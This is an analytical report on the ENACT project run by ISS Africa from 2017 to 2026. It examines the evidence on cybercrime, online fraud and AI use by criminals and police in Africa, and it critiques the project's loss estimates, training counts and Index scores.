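# ISS Africa and the ENACT project on AI, cybercrime and organised crime in Africa

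## How ENACT was set up and what it first said about cybercrime (from 2017)

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) is an African non-profit organisation that researches security, crime and justice, advises governments and the African Union, and trains officials. It is more than three decades old and has offices in Pretoria, Nairobi, Addis Ababa and Dakar. ISS describes itself on its *What we do* page as the only pan-African civil society organisation in its field. From 2017 until the funding ended in January 2026, ISS led ENACT (Enhancing Africa's Response to Transnational Organised Crime), a research and training project that the European Union (EU) financed under its Pan-African Programme.

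ISS shared the work with two other bodies. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, trained police analysts and wrote intelligence reports. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a civil society organisation with a network of more than 200 experts, led the Africa Organised Crime Index (the Index), which scores every African country on organised crime and on its capacity to resist it. ISS staffed regional observatories that tracked criminal markets, and it ran workshops for police and officials. Ewi (2026), the project's technical coordinator at ISS, says the idea dates from 2016 and arose from a shortage of systematic data on organised crime in Africa. Ewi names illegal migration, trafficking in people, drugs and arms, and financial crime as early priorities. Cybercrime is not among them, but ENACT took it up within its first year.

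INTERPOL's *Project ENACT* web page gives the whole consortium's budget as €26 million for 2017 to 2025. The European Union lists a third phase worth €6 million, from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2026. It is unclear whether the €26 million includes this €6 million, because INTERPOL's *Project ENACT* (2023), a factsheet from April of that year, gave the same total before the third phase began. The listed dates of the phases also overlap, since ENACT's 2023 brochure *Enhancing Africa’s response to transnational organised crime* dates the second phase from February 2022 to December 2025. The French and German foreign ministries gave INTERPOL additional money for its part in the project.

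### Two kinds of cybercrime

Cyber-dependent crime can exist only through computers and networks. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to release them. Cyber-enabled crime is an older type of crime that offenders commit or expand through the internet. Human trafficking is far older than the web, but the web gave recruiters a cheaper way to find people. INTERPOL's *Online African organized crime from surface to dark web* (2020) describes a police operation in Niger in January 2020 that freed 232 trafficking victims. Traffickers had recruited 180 of them, all men, online from Ghana with promises of decent work.

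INTERPOL's analysts complained that many sources lump the two kinds together as "cybercrime", so an estimate of losses may mix attacks on computers with ordinary swindles by email. Some offences also combine the two. In business email compromise, criminals break into a company's email, or trick someone into describing how the company pays its bills, and then persuade an employee to transfer money to them.

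The trickery in that example is social engineering, which means getting money, access or data by deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system. Advance-fee fraud depends on it, with the victim paying up front for a job, prize or investment return that never comes. Nigerians call such schemes "419" after the fraud section of their criminal code. INTERPOL's *Mobile money and organized crime in Africa* (2020) describes a case in which a well-known figure used a social media page to offer motorcycles to the young people of his town, with a registration fee of 200 Kenyan shillings (about US$2). Fraudsters copied the page, put up their own payment number and collected the money.

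### The first figures

*Africa's changing place in the global criminal economy* (Shaw 2017) was the first report in ENACT's continental series, written by Mark Shaw, the director of GI-TOC. About three of its roughly thirty pages cover cybercrime. It groups cybercrime with migrant smuggling and counterfeit goods as crimes of aspiration, which the people involved tend to see as a way to get on in life. This view has some merit, but the evidence is thin and was already old in 2017. The interviewee Shaw paraphrases as saying that fraud is about cleverness comes from his own 2001 study of West African networks in South Africa.

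Shaw and Laura Adal, an analyst at GI-TOC, then condensed the pages into "Known unknowns", a short article for the Observer series on ENACT's website. Its most striking figures are for South Africa, where 73% of adults had experienced cybercrime, at a cost of US$337 million to the economy. Both figures come from a web page that the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international body for cyber capacity-building, published in June 2016. Shaw doesn't give the sample, the survey question or the year of the losses. The article also changes the longer report's wording from "have reportedly experienced" to "reported having experienced", which makes a second-hand number look like a survey result.

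Other figures in the article are older. The estimate that 80% of Africa's personal computers carried viruses or other malicious software and the claim that cybercrime was growing faster in Africa than anywhere else both go back to a 2014 brief from the UN Economic Commission for Africa. A 42% rise in targeted attacks refers to 2012. The article dates some of these numbers but not others, so readers could not easily tell how old they were.

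The cost figures are the weakest part. Besides the US$337 million, Shaw cites a figure of R1 billion a year (about US$76 million) in losses from the South African Banking Risk Information Centre, an industry body, with debit-card fraud accounting for almost half. Losses to banks and losses to the whole economy can differ, but Shaw does not reconcile the two figures. For the continent, Shaw cites US$895 million from a 2016 report by the cybersecurity firm Serianu. Shaw also takes figures for Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania, Ghana and Uganda from that report, and they add up to exactly US$895 million. The "African" total therefore appears to cover only those five countries and leave out South Africa, which Shaw names as the continent's top target. Serianu also counted spending on antivirus software and insurance, and damage to reputations, so the total is much higher than the amount criminals took.

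INTERPOL's online crime report offers a later set of estimates, for 2017. In millions of US dollars, they compare as follows.

| Area | Shaw | INTERPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 895 | 3,500 |
| Nigeria | 550 | 649 |
| Kenya | 175 | 210 |
| South Africa | 337 or about 76 | about 157 |

The later continental total for losses is nearly four times the earlier one, but most of the difference probably comes from counting more countries. The estimates for Nigeria and Kenya rose by only about a fifth.

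Shaw acknowledged that no comprehensive assessment of the threat in Africa existed. Victims hid their losses, the online market was new, and much of what was known came from private security firms. Their data is valuable because they see attacks that police never hear of, but they also sell protection against those attacks, so they have no reason to estimate low.

Shaw and Adal worried most about mobile malware, malicious software that infects phones. They linked its rise to the opening of telecommunications markets and the spread of cheap handsets. The link is reasonable because so many Africans go online only by phone, but neither text includes a figure for mobile malware. The closest figure is a 2016 count of 8.5 million malware incidents of all kinds originating in Africa, 1.5% of the world total. That is a modest share for a continent with some 300 million people online, and it is little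 evidence of how many Africans were victims.

The argument that has lasted best does not depend on an estimate of losses. Shaw argues that people do not understand cybercrime or know which authority deals with it, so victims either fail to notice the offence or do not report it. Police then have few cases, offenders run little risk of prosecution, and the crime is profitable. Shaw also cites a shortage of trained professionals, weak laws and a lack of political will. The article links poor understanding to a low risk of prosecution without mentioning reporting, which makes the reasoning harder to follow. Neither Shaw nor the article counts complaints, prosecutions or convictions in any country. The argument was still a hypothesis in 2017, though a plausible one that would also explain why such counts are scarce.

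### What INTERPOL added in 2020

Three years later, INTERPOL's two ENACT reports added some detail. The first, in June 2020, covered mobile money, which lets people make payments and store money through a phone account without a bank. Safaricom and Vodafone launched M-PESA, the service that made mobile money popular, in 2007. By the end of 2018, sub-Saharan Africa had more than 350 million registered accounts, and over US$301 billion had passed through them.

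Fraud was possible at almost every point in this system. Callers posing as someone trustworthy tricked customers into revealing their PINs. Agents, who take in and pay out cash, split transactions to earn extra commission, or invented customers. Criminals also had a victim's phone number moved to a new SIM card, which gave them access to the account. INTERPOL found that weak identity checks were behind much of this fraud. Gangs in Eastern Africa paid unemployed people to register SIM cards, then used the accounts or sold them on, so investigators who traced a payment found someone who knew nothing of the crime.

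Even when a victim complains, police may be unable to find the offender. Adding to the 2017 argument, INTERPOL's analysts reported that police forces lacked the training and resources to collect technical evidence and present it in court. They also reported "a marked increase in conviction rates" for mobile money crime, but gave no rate, country or year. Both findings can be true, since convictions may rise from almost nothing, but outsiders cannot check the reported increase without those details.

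The July report on online crime covered subjects ranging from fraud to stolen cars and wildlife. It described financial crime as the most prevalent kind, and its most useful section is on business email compromise. London Blue, a Nigerian gang with members in Britain, ran this fraud much like a company. It used commercial data providers to find targets and had a list of more than 50,000 corporate officials in 82 countries. Gangs of this type often route stolen money through "mules", people in the victim's country who pass it through their own bank accounts for a share. Some mules are themselves victims of romance scams. Other fraudsters had moved into wildlife trafficking, one of ENACT's more traditional subjects. In Western Africa, some former "Yahoo Boys", as the region's online swindlers are known, were selling pangolin scales and ivory over the internet.

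The report's reliability is harder to judge. INTERPOL combined police information with news stories, company reports and official statistics, then removed the police material from the public version. The remaining findings are hedged with "likely" and "most probably", and often rely on press or industry sources. The report also contains mistakes, including a claim that the cost of cyber fraud in Rwanda "more than doubled" between 2017 and 2018, when the amounts given show a fifteenfold increase, from US$432,019 to US$6,480,294. INTERPOL's press release, *Online crime in Africa a bigger threat than ever before* (2020), repeated the claim of doubling along with the higher amount.

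The report's evidence on the law is stronger, because ratifications can be counted. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014. By January 2020, only 14 of its 55 members had signed it and seven had ratified it, out of the 15 ratifications needed to bring it into force.

### Training police to analyse crime

ENACT's practical response to weak policing was criminal intelligence analysis, in which officers combine information from separate cases to find links between people, places and money. INTERPOL helped national police forces set up units for this work, providing computers and software, training the officers and mentoring them for the life of the project. Seven units existed by the time of the 2023 brochure, in Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, Malawi, Niger, Tanzania and Uganda. Namibia, Senegal and Togo followed. All ten use I-24/7, INTERPOL's secure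 communications network, which according to ENACT (2025) gives them better access to INTERPOL's global databases.

INTERPOL's *Human trafficking into the Southern African region* (2021) shows a little of what a unit does. It describes the movement of Ethiopians southwards, drawing mainly on work with the Malawian police and their analysis unit, and leaves out details to protect open investigations. INTERPOL also credits the units with helping to break up criminal groups, but does not name the groups or say how many there were.

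By 2023 INTERPOL had taught analysis to 475 officers from 52 countries and certified 59 trainers from 35 countries, who could then teach colleagues at home. INTERPOL's closing summary, *Project ENACT* (2026), gives a total of 600 officers trained over 30 courses.

ISS had its own training coordinator in Pretoria, and the wider project held workshops and field exercises for police and courses for journalists and civil society groups. Ewi counts nearly 8,300 law enforcement officers at 45 training events, a much larger total than INTERPOL's. That averages more than 180 people an event, compared with about 33 at the project's seminars and meetings, so the total may be closer to a count of attendance than of people who completed a course.

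These counts show how widely the training spread, but not whether the officers stayed in analysis or whether their work led to better cases. Almost every African country had at least one officer who had taken an ENACT course, and the certified trainers gave the teaching some chance of continuing after the funding ended. INTERPOL's only outcome figures come from womENACTion, its network for female officers, where 85% were applying their new skills and half had joined intelligence units. The summary does not give the number of women who answered or identify who asked them. None of the totals separates cybercrime from the rest, and a course in linking suspects does not teach digital forensics, the recovery of data from phones and computers in a form that a court will accept.

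An outside evaluation could have settled some of this, but none appears to be public. The achievements listed on the EU's page are outputs reported by the funder. ENACT (2025) held a review conference in Nairobi that November, where the heads of the Malawi, Tanzania and Gabon units spoke, but the partners drew up its programme and supplied many of the speakers.

The closest thing to an independent check is a survey of police forces by INTERPOL, itself an ENACT partner. In June 2025, INTERPOL (2025) reported that 90% of African countries said their capacity to investigate or prosecute still needed "significant improvement". The weakness Shaw described in 2017 was clearly still there. It would be unfair to blame ENACT for this, because it had only a few million euros a year to cover a whole continent and many crimes besides online fraud.

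## The first studies of AI in crime and policing (2023 to 2024)

On 29 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, ENACT published *AI and organised crime in Africa* (2023), an Observer article by Romi Sigsworth, a research consultant at ISS. A shorter version, *Risks and rewards of AI for organised crime in Africa*, followed on the ISS website in July. Sigsworth called AI "nascent" in Africa and described how criminals and police could use it. Her account of the technology is now out of date. By December 2025, ISPA (2025), South Africa's internet industry body, was warning that a few minutes of recorded speech were enough to imitate anyone's voice. ENACT's last Index and later ISS research cover AI in scams in more detail.

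### Criminal uses

The main fraud case in both versions took place in the UK in March 2019, when the chief executive of an energy firm took a call from someone he believed to be the head of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (US$243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he obeyed. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), citing the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. Apart from the cloned voice, this was ordinary social engineering. As in business email compromise, the fraud relied on an urgent order to someone with the power to pay.

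The other uses Sigsworth names have less behind them.

| Criminal use | Evidence given | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | One fraud, in 2019 | United Kingdom |
| Drones for spying and surveillance | General statement, no case | Africa |
| Attack drones under AI control | General statement about drug cartels | Mexico |
| Phishing and ransomware | General statement, no AI case | None named |
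| Deepfakes of account holders or politicians | Possibility | None named |
| Satellite data for planning smuggling routes | Possibility | None named |
| Attacks on biometric checks and security systems | Possibility | None named |
| AI-enabled attacks on personal data, for blackmail | Possibility | None named |

None of these is a documented case of African criminals using AI. The drones come closest, but people can fly camera drones without AI. The article's subtitle describes AI in Africa as "already being used by organised criminals and law enforcement", but the text supports this only for law enforcement. The list is still a reasonable forecast. A fraud that worked by phone between Germany and Britain could work as well in Johannesburg, and the under-reporting that Shaw described in 2017 would have hidden early cases.

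The South African figures look more like evidence. In June Sigsworth cited a 284% rise in impersonation crimes, and in July a 356% rise in impersonation fraud. Both come from the Southern African Fraud Prevention Service, a non-profit, but they cover different periods. The service's 2022 statistics, which Bullion PR and Communication announced in *Significant increase in fraud as criminals take advantage*, compare the first five months of 2022 with the same months of 2021. The 356% rise covers the year from April 2022 to April 2023.

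Neither figure separates out the use of AI. In *SA records massive jump in impersonation attacks* (2022), ITWeb described the criminals' methods as phishing, smishing and vishing (deceptive emails, text messages and phone calls). BusinessTech reported in *Alarming rise in identity theft in South Africa* (2023) that the service blamed the 356% rise on "data leaks and compromised personal data", and Mzekandaba reported the same cause in *Data leaks cause SA's impersonation fraud uptick* (2023). A fraudster who has someone's leaked identity number can often open an account without imitating that person's voice.

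Later reports dropped the original date of the 356% figure. Daily Maverick (2025) gave it as the rise between 2023 and 2024, while Moonstone's *Impersonation fraud skyrockets by 337%, targeting financial sector* took its 337% from the service's 2024 statistics. ISPA then used 356% in its warning about voice cloning, which made a rise that the service had first attributed to leaked data look like a measure of AI fraud.

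### How the police tools work

Sigsworth points out that private security companies in Africa often have better technology than the police, many of whom lack basic internet access. Vumacam, one such company, had more than 2,000 cameras in Johannesburg that read number plates. Software converts each plate to text and checks it against the South African Police Service's database of suspicious or stolen vehicles. A match can trigger an alert while the car is still nearby. Sigsworth credits the partnership between Vumacam and the police with "several arrests" but doesn't say how many. The system can miss a stolen car if the thief changes the plates, and police may stop an owner whose recovered car is still in the database.

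Project Scarface, from the security company Bidvest Protea Coin, uses facial recognition software, which converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with those of stored photographs and reports a match if they are close enough. Loosening the threshold for a match means missing fewer suspects but flagging more innocent passers-by. The company had only recently announced the rollout, so there were no results to report. Sigsworth writes that the images can serve as evidence in criminal cases, but cites no case in which they did.

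EarthRanger helps managers of parks and reserves. Sigsworth describes it as using AI and predictive analytics, though much of its work is simpler. *The rising tide of conservation technology* (2025), a review by specialists who include staff of the institute that makes EarthRanger, describes it as a web application that puts ranger reports and data from tracking collars and sensors on one map. Managers can draw a virtual boundary and receive an alert when a collared animal crosses it into a dangerous area, a useful function that doesn't require AI. Sigsworth credits EarthRanger with helping to dismantle poaching rings in Tanzania's Grumeti reserve. According to the review, data entry mistakes make the map inaccurate, the system needs an internet connection and an operations room, and alerts achieve little where there are few rangers to respond. EarthRanger also monitors particular sites,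 so it may miss the traffickers and buyers further along the chain.

The Africa Regional Data Cube holds 17 years of satellite data on Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. It stacks 8,000 scenes so that an analyst can compare the same piece of ground on different dates and see, for example, where bare earth has replaced vegetation. Sigsworth suggests that this could help police find illegal mines in Ghana. The cube is closer to a well-prepared archive that people can search with or without AI, though she calls it an AI system.

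### The 2024 paper on environmental crime

A year later, Sigsworth's narrower study, *Harnessing artificial intelligence to address organised environmental crime in Africa* (2024), centred on poaching, illegal fishing and illegal mining, according to The Global Observatory's *Can AI Turn the Tide on Organized Environmental Crime in Africa?* (2024), which republished her summary. These crimes often happen in remote places, cross borders and rank low among police priorities, so software that sorts images or records of ship movements could save understaffed police a lot of work.

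The 28-page paper surveys systems in use. For the ISS summary, *AI can turn the tide on organised environmental crime in Africa*, Sigsworth spoke to people who build or run these systems. They know the systems well but have an interest in presenting them favourably. The summary gives results without a comparison, such as the number of arrests in the same reserve before the technology arrived.

TrailGuard AI has the most concrete results. It uses small, camouflaged cameras along trails where local intelligence points to a threat. When a person or an animal triggers a camera, the image can reach a ranger's phone in about 30 seconds if the mobile signal is good, according to Eric Dinerstein of RESOLVE, the non-profit that helped develop the system. AI models save battery power by filtering out 99% of false positives, such as images triggered by swaying grass. Sigsworth gives no figure for how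 many poachers the cameras miss.

During a test phase in East Africa, TrailGuard helped the authorities arrest 30 poachers and confiscate nearly 600 kg of bushmeat. These are worthwhile results, though the number of convictions is unknown. TrailGuard was first deployed in 2018 at Grumeti, the reserve where Sigsworth had earlier credited EarthRanger with breaking up poaching rings. It's hard to tell how much either system added to the rangers' work.

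Operation Pangolin, which began in 2023, works in Gabon and Cameroon. Universities, conservation groups and Gabon's national parks agency use AI to recognise pangolins in camera images. They combine the sightings with ranger patrol records to predict where poaching will happen, and they hope eventually to predict trafficking routes and markets. Bistra Dilkina, a member of the project, told ISS that an "AI tool is an empty shell without local data". The project had no arrests to report.

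Skylight searches satellite data for ships that move suspiciously and alerts coastguards, who decide whether a vessel is breaking their country's law. About 70 countries use it, including Madagascar, Kenya and Gabon. Its programme manager, Ted Schmitt, said coastguards had boarded vessels and uncovered illegal fishing with its help, but the summary doesn't say how often. Digital Earth Africa prepares satellite images in which artificial ponds, cleared vegetation and new access roads may reveal a mine. Ghana's government works with it to find mining outside legal concessions. This is a sensible use of the images, because comparing them with a map of concessions can show whether a mine is inside a legal concession.

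### Obstacles and recommendations

Sigsworth lists these obstacles: too little local data, poor communications and digital infrastructure, a shortage of technical skills, little investment in research, and regulation that lags behind the technology. Police may also lack the means to respond to crimes the software finds.

Sigsworth makes five recommendations. African governments and organisations should invest in large local datasets, and countries need better digital and communications infrastructure to make AI tools affordable. Police forces should teach technology and AI skills in basic and professional training. Legislation should protect data and privacy and regulate AI, possibly guided by the African Union's white paper and roadmap on AI. Stronger partnerships with private companies should give police the tools and training they need.

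The five proposals are sensible, but none puts more rangers or patrol boats in the field, and none mentions corruption. In an earlier ENACT policy brief, the wildlife crime specialists Cochrane and Glasson (2022) had argued that decisions about technology must first take account of corruption, which they called a core enabler of wildlife crime. A fast alert from TrailGuard, for example, is useless if it goes to an official whom the poachers have paid.

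Later work by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), ENACT's former partner, supports Sigsworth's view of the obstacles. GI-TOC's *Artificial intelligence for environmental crime enforcement* (2026) grew out of a workshop with 26 participants in Bangkok. Its main finding is that weak data, unclear law and overstretched institutions hold AI back more than technical shortcomings do. The tools are hardest to run where they are most needed, and many pilots collapse when the initial funding ends. South Africa's Environmental Enforcement Fusion Centre, which coordinates work against poaching, is still testing AI that links cases through financial, location and phone records. Early results include faster intelligence reports, but GI-TOC gives no figures.

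GI-TOC also warns that detection does not automatically lead to enforcement. One camera network, wpsWatch, processes about 40,000 images a day worldwide and has contributed to more than 1,000 detections, but only "several arrests". In many countries, AI outputs are also unlikely to meet the courts' standard for evidence in the near term, so police can use them to direct an investigation but probably not to prove a case.

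### Sigsworth's objections to police AI

Sigsworth raised most of the objections herself in 2023. AI needs uninterrupted power, a stable internet connection and the capacity to store and process large amounts of data, so she expected it to spread unevenly across the continent. Police who rely on it are also vulnerable when it fails or when criminals attack it.

She also warned that predictive policing can reinforce discrimination. The software is trained on records of past crime, which partly reflect where police chose to look. It then sends police back to the same places, where they find more crime and create more records. Operation Pangolin could have a similar problem, because patrol records contain the most information about areas that rangers already visit. GI-TOC describes a related effect in which monitoring exposes small-scale fishers and miners while the networks behind larger crimes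 stay hidden.

Vumacam illustrates Sigsworth's concern about private data collection. Its cameras have to read every car's plates to find a stolen one, and the company has come under scrutiny for gathering location data on people with no links to crime. Political surveillance is a more serious danger. In Zimbabwe, human rights advocates feared how the government might use Chinese-developed facial recognition software, and it was unclear who owned the data. Sigsworth reports this fear but documents no case of misuse. She also cites a September 2021 call by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, for a moratorium on government uses of AI that threaten human rights.

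Sigsworth's main remedy, legislation, suits a company like Vumacam better than a government like Zimbabwe's. A data protection law can restrain a company if a regulator enforces it, but a government that wants to watch its opponents can write itself an exemption. The tools also differ in their benefits and in how many people they affect. Skylight tracks ships and affects few bystanders, whereas face recognition in a city covers everyone who walks past, and Sigsworth had no measured results to weigh against that loss of privacy.

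### The Yahoo Boys

In August 2024, ENACT published *Yahoo Boys scammers dabble in dark magic* by Feyi Ogunade, who coordinated the project's West African observatory. The article does not mention AI. The Yahoo Boys are named after the Yahoo email accounts they used for advance-fee fraud. Ogunade interviewed an intelligence official named Abdulrahman Adebowale, an anonymous official of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, and a 24-year-old with a master's degree in cybersecurity management whom police had arrested on suspicion of internet fraud.

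The suspect described "Yahoo Plus", in which fraudsters add rituals to romance scams, phishing and business email compromise because they believe the rituals bring success and protect them from detection. He said that in "Yahoo Plus Plus" they kidnap and kill people for body parts. He denied taking part, and he knew some of the most gruesome details only from hearsay. Ogunade also writes that scammers "hypnotise" victims online, but offers no evidence that they use anything beyond ordinary persuasion. The article is better evidence of what people in the trade believe than of how many killings take place.

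Its account of how the business runs is more useful. Adebowale said fraudsters had set up schools that taught recruits to swindle people and avoid the law. Ogunade also describes a network that includes police officers and bank officials. A group with trained staff and protection can make a good living from patient email fraud. Ogunade doesn't mention AI, and none of the methods described require it, though the Yahoo Boys may have been using it by 2024.

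The figures are weaker. Ogunade reports a 174% rise in Nigerian cybercrimes within six months of 2022 and losses of US$706 million in 2023. That loss is only about 9% above INTERPOL's estimate for 2017, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep rise unless the average theft became much smaller or the two estimates counted different things.

Nigeria's government had set up specialised police units and increased its tracking of illicit money, and President Bola Tinubu had promised to retrain Yahoo Boys as "tech experts". Adebowale wanted job creation and more modern equipment for cybercrime investigators. Arrests and prosecutions had increased, but critics said they mainly reached lower-level participants, and the country's 2021 cybersecurity policy remained largely unimplemented.

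## The last Africa Organised Crime Index and the end of ENACT (2025)

The fourth and last edition of the Index came out in Nairobi on 17 November 2025. ENACT's *Africa Organised Crime Index 2025* (2025) covers all 54 African countries and devotes a chapter to cybercrime and online fraud. About 160 people contributed to it over two years, and the information dates mainly from 2024.

### How the Index works

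Experts give each country 32 scores between 1 and 10. Fifteen are for criminal markets, such as human trafficking, the cocaine trade and cyber-dependent crime. Five are for types of criminal actor: mafia-style groups, looser criminal networks, foreign actors, private sector actors and state-embedded actors (officials or politicians who take part in organised crime or protect it). The other twelve measure resilience, including policing, the courts, victim support and the work of the media and civil society.

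GI-TOC's researchers first collect data on a country. Experts then score it anonymously and independently, using those data and their own knowledge, and other specialists review the results. According to *Organised Crime Index*, ENACT's web page on the method, a market's score reflects its scope, scale, value and non-monetary harm, so a trade that earns little can still score highly.

The criminality score is the mean of two averages, one for criminal markets and one for criminal actors. Nigeria's fifteen markets average 7.33 and its five actor types average 7.30, giving a criminality score of 7.32. Between 2023 and 2025, Nigeria's score for cyber-dependent crime fell by 1.5 points, a big drop on a ten-point scale. Because this is only one of fifteen markets, the drop lowered the market average by 0.1 and the criminality score by 0.05. Nigeria's criminality score still rose by 0.04 because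 other scores increased, including a one-point rise for mafia-style groups.

Scores have equal weight within each group, but there are three times as many markets as actor types, so one actor type affects the total as much as three markets. A country's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to its level of cybercrime. ENACT found a moderate correlation (0.56) between cyber-dependent crime and criminal markets overall, but the Democratic Republic of Congo has the highest criminality score in Africa and a cyber-dependent crime score of only 1.5.

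Average criminality rose from 4.97 in 2019 to 5.34 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the Index added five markets and one actor type in 2023. The twelve resilience indicators stayed the same, and their average fell from 3.86 to 3.79. The title of ISS's press release, *2025 index reveals surging organised crime and weakening defences across Africa* (2025), is much too dramatic for a fall of 0.07 in six years. The ranking tables also give no margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a change that small is meaningful.

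### Less cybercrime, more financial crime

Cyber-dependent crime is the lowest-scoring of the fifteen markets, and its average fell from 3.59 in 2023 to 3.51 in 2025. ENACT attributes the low score to expensive internet access, weak infrastructure and the small share of people online (38% of Africans in 2024, against 68% worldwide). Financial crime has the highest score, and it grew faster than any other market. Its average across the country scores is 6.32, up by 0.37.

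| Region | Cyber-dependent crime, 2025 | Change since 2023 | Financial crime, 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 2.73 | −0.14 | 5.95 | +0.77 |
| East Africa | 3.94 | +0.28 | 6.78 | +0.17 |
| North Africa | 3.50 | +0.25 | 7.83 | 0.00 |
| Southern Africa | 3.88 | +0.27 | 6.00 | +0.46 |
| West Africa | 3.50 | −0.70 | 6.00 | +0.27 |

GI-TOC's press release *Organised crime continues to grow in Africa, according to new index* (2025) reports that cyber-dependent crime rose in four of the five regions, and the ISS press release repeats the claim for "cyber crime". The Index itself shows that it rose in three regions and fell in two. Financial crime did rise in four regions, so someone may have mixed up the two markets.

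The fall in Africa's average score came entirely from West Africa, where ten of the fifteen countries scored lower than in 2023 and only Sierra Leone scored higher. The average for the rest of the continent rose, and ENACT doesn't explain the difference.

One possible reason is confusion over which crimes belong in each market. ENACT defines online fraud as financial crime, but the same page lists online scams, phishing and business email compromise as cyber-dependent, and the conclusion lists online fraud that way too. INTERPOL's analysts complained about this kind of mixing in 2020. If experts moved scams from cybercrime to financial crime between editions, cybercrime would appear to fall and financial crime to rise. That pattern appears in Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Gambia, though the changes there could also be real.

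The three countries that the chapter singles out for high cybercrime moved in different directions.

| Score in 2025 (change since 2023) | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-dependent crime | 8.0 (0.0) | 6.5 (−1.5) | 8.0 (+1.0) |
| Financial crime | 8.0 (+0.5) | 8.0 (+1.0) | 7.5 (0.0) |
| Law enforcement | 5.0 (+0.5) | 5.5 (+0.5) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Overall criminality | 7.18 (+0.16) | 7.32 (+0.04) | 7.43 (+0.25) |
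| Overall resilience | 5.17 (−0.16) | 5.46 (−0.33) | 5.67 (+0.04) |

GI-TOC named all three as places where cyber-dependent crime was increasing, but only South Africa's score went up. All three are also among the ten most resilient countries in Africa. This overlap is probably because they have more people and businesses online to attack and are better at noticing attacks.

ENACT links the growth in financial crime to online fraud, citing increases in Nigeria, Angola, Ghana, Zambia and Kenya. This is plausible for those countries, but the financial crime score rose most in the Central African Republic (2.0 points) and Chad (1.5), which have little cybercrime by the Index's scores. It did not rise in South Africa, which has a lot of cybercrime. The score also covers offline offences, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from the internet.

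The authors warn that there is probably more cyber-dependent crime than the evidence shows, because African countries have limited means of detecting attacks, reporting them and collecting data. Some attacks are obvious, such as the ransomware attack in June 2024 that cut off access to tests and laboratory documents at South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, but a smaller firm that quietly pays a ransom may never be counted. Shaw described much the same problem in 2017. It affects the Index because experts can't score attacks that nobody has detected, so a falling score may mean fewer attacks or only less information about them.

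### The loss figures

ENACT puts the direct cost of cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime in Africa at over US$3 billion a year. A few pages later, it reports that online scams cost South Africa 3.4% of its GDP in 2024, and Kenya 3.6%. South Africa's economy is worth about US$400 billion, so its losses alone would be more than US$13 billion, over four times the total given for the continent.

The US$3 billion figure is almost certainly a mistake. ENACT took it from *Over half of Africans fear financial losses from cybercrime, survey finds* (2025), a press release by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. The release gives US$3 billion as the amount that South Africa alone lost to digital banking and mobile app crime in 2023, citing the South African Banking Risk Information Centre (SABRIC). Less than three weeks earlier, in *The Rising Tide of Cybercrime Concerns in Africa*, KnowBe4's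 Anna Collard (2025) had put that loss at "over R1 billion", or about US$55 million. BusinessTech's *R2.4 billion stolen from South Africans* (2026) confirms the lower amount, at R1.09 billion.

SABRIC (2024) put all financial crime losses for 2023, including card fraud and physical robbery, at almost R3.3 billion. The US$3 billion figure may be that total with rand mistaken for dollars. However the error arose, ENACT then presented a South African figure as one for the whole continent.

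The GDP shares come from a 2024 report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud group. They are hard to reconcile with the banks' records, which according to BusinessTech show about R1.9 billion in digital banking crime that year, or roughly 0.03% of GDP. The banks count only losses that clients claim, and many victims never claim. Even so, both figures can be right only if the banks' count misses about 99% of scam losses. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* reports that INTERPOL later estimated African cybercrime losses at US$484 million, which is also far below US$3 billion.

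### AI and the fraud schools

The chapter's main claims about AI concern phishing and romance scams. Criminals use AI to write phishing messages in local languages and adapt them to local customs. This removes an old warning sign, a clumsy message in the wrong language, and lets gangs target people they couldn't previously have written to. In romance scams, fraudsters buy hacked social media accounts, invent a person and court comparatively wealthy victims, mostly in the Global North. ENACT reports that they now do this with chatbots, realistic altered photographs and deepfakes.

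These claims go further than Sigsworth's in 2023, which treated deepfakes only as a possibility, but the evidence is second-hand. ENACT's source for the messages in local languages is a January 2025 article from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Its source for the chatbots and deepfakes is a 2024 Guardian story about West African fraudsters moving into sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail. The chapter describes no African case in which AI was decisive, and none of the 32 scores measures the use of AI. INTERPOL (2026) later said that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa.

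"Hustle academies" are informal schools, mostly online and especially common in Nigeria and Ghana, that train recruits in strategy, manipulation and technology. The Nigerian official whom Ogunade interviewed in 2024 had described something similar. ENACT blames unemployment and the glamour of fraudsters who show off cars and houses for the academies. Its account relies on an article by the criminologists Suleman Lazarus and Mark Button and on press reports, and gives no number of schools or students. The idea still matters for policing, because arresting one fraudster achieves little if a school can replace him within weeks.

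### Scam centres move to Africa

In a scam centre, many fraudsters work under one management, some of them possibly against their will. New Lines Magazine's *Inside Operation Serengeti 2.0 and Africa’s War on Cybercrime* describes one that Zambian police raided in Lusaka in August 2025. Young Zambians, probably trafficked, phoned people abroad with a script that promised profits from cryptocurrency. They moved anyone interested to WhatsApp or Telegram, then to a fake investment site where the victim's balance appeared to grow. The site encouraged more deposits and blocked withdrawals. Police arrested 15 men and found 372 forged passports. The scheme had taken US$300 million from 65,000 people, in countries as far apart as Peru and Singapore.

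ENACT reports growing involvement by East and South East Asian networks, particularly Chinese ones, after police operations in Angola, Nigeria and Zambia. Traffickers take Africans to work in compounds in Asia, and experienced scammers from Asia set up in Africa. ENACT's sources are the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and *ADF*, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, which has its own reasons to write about Chinese crime in Africa.

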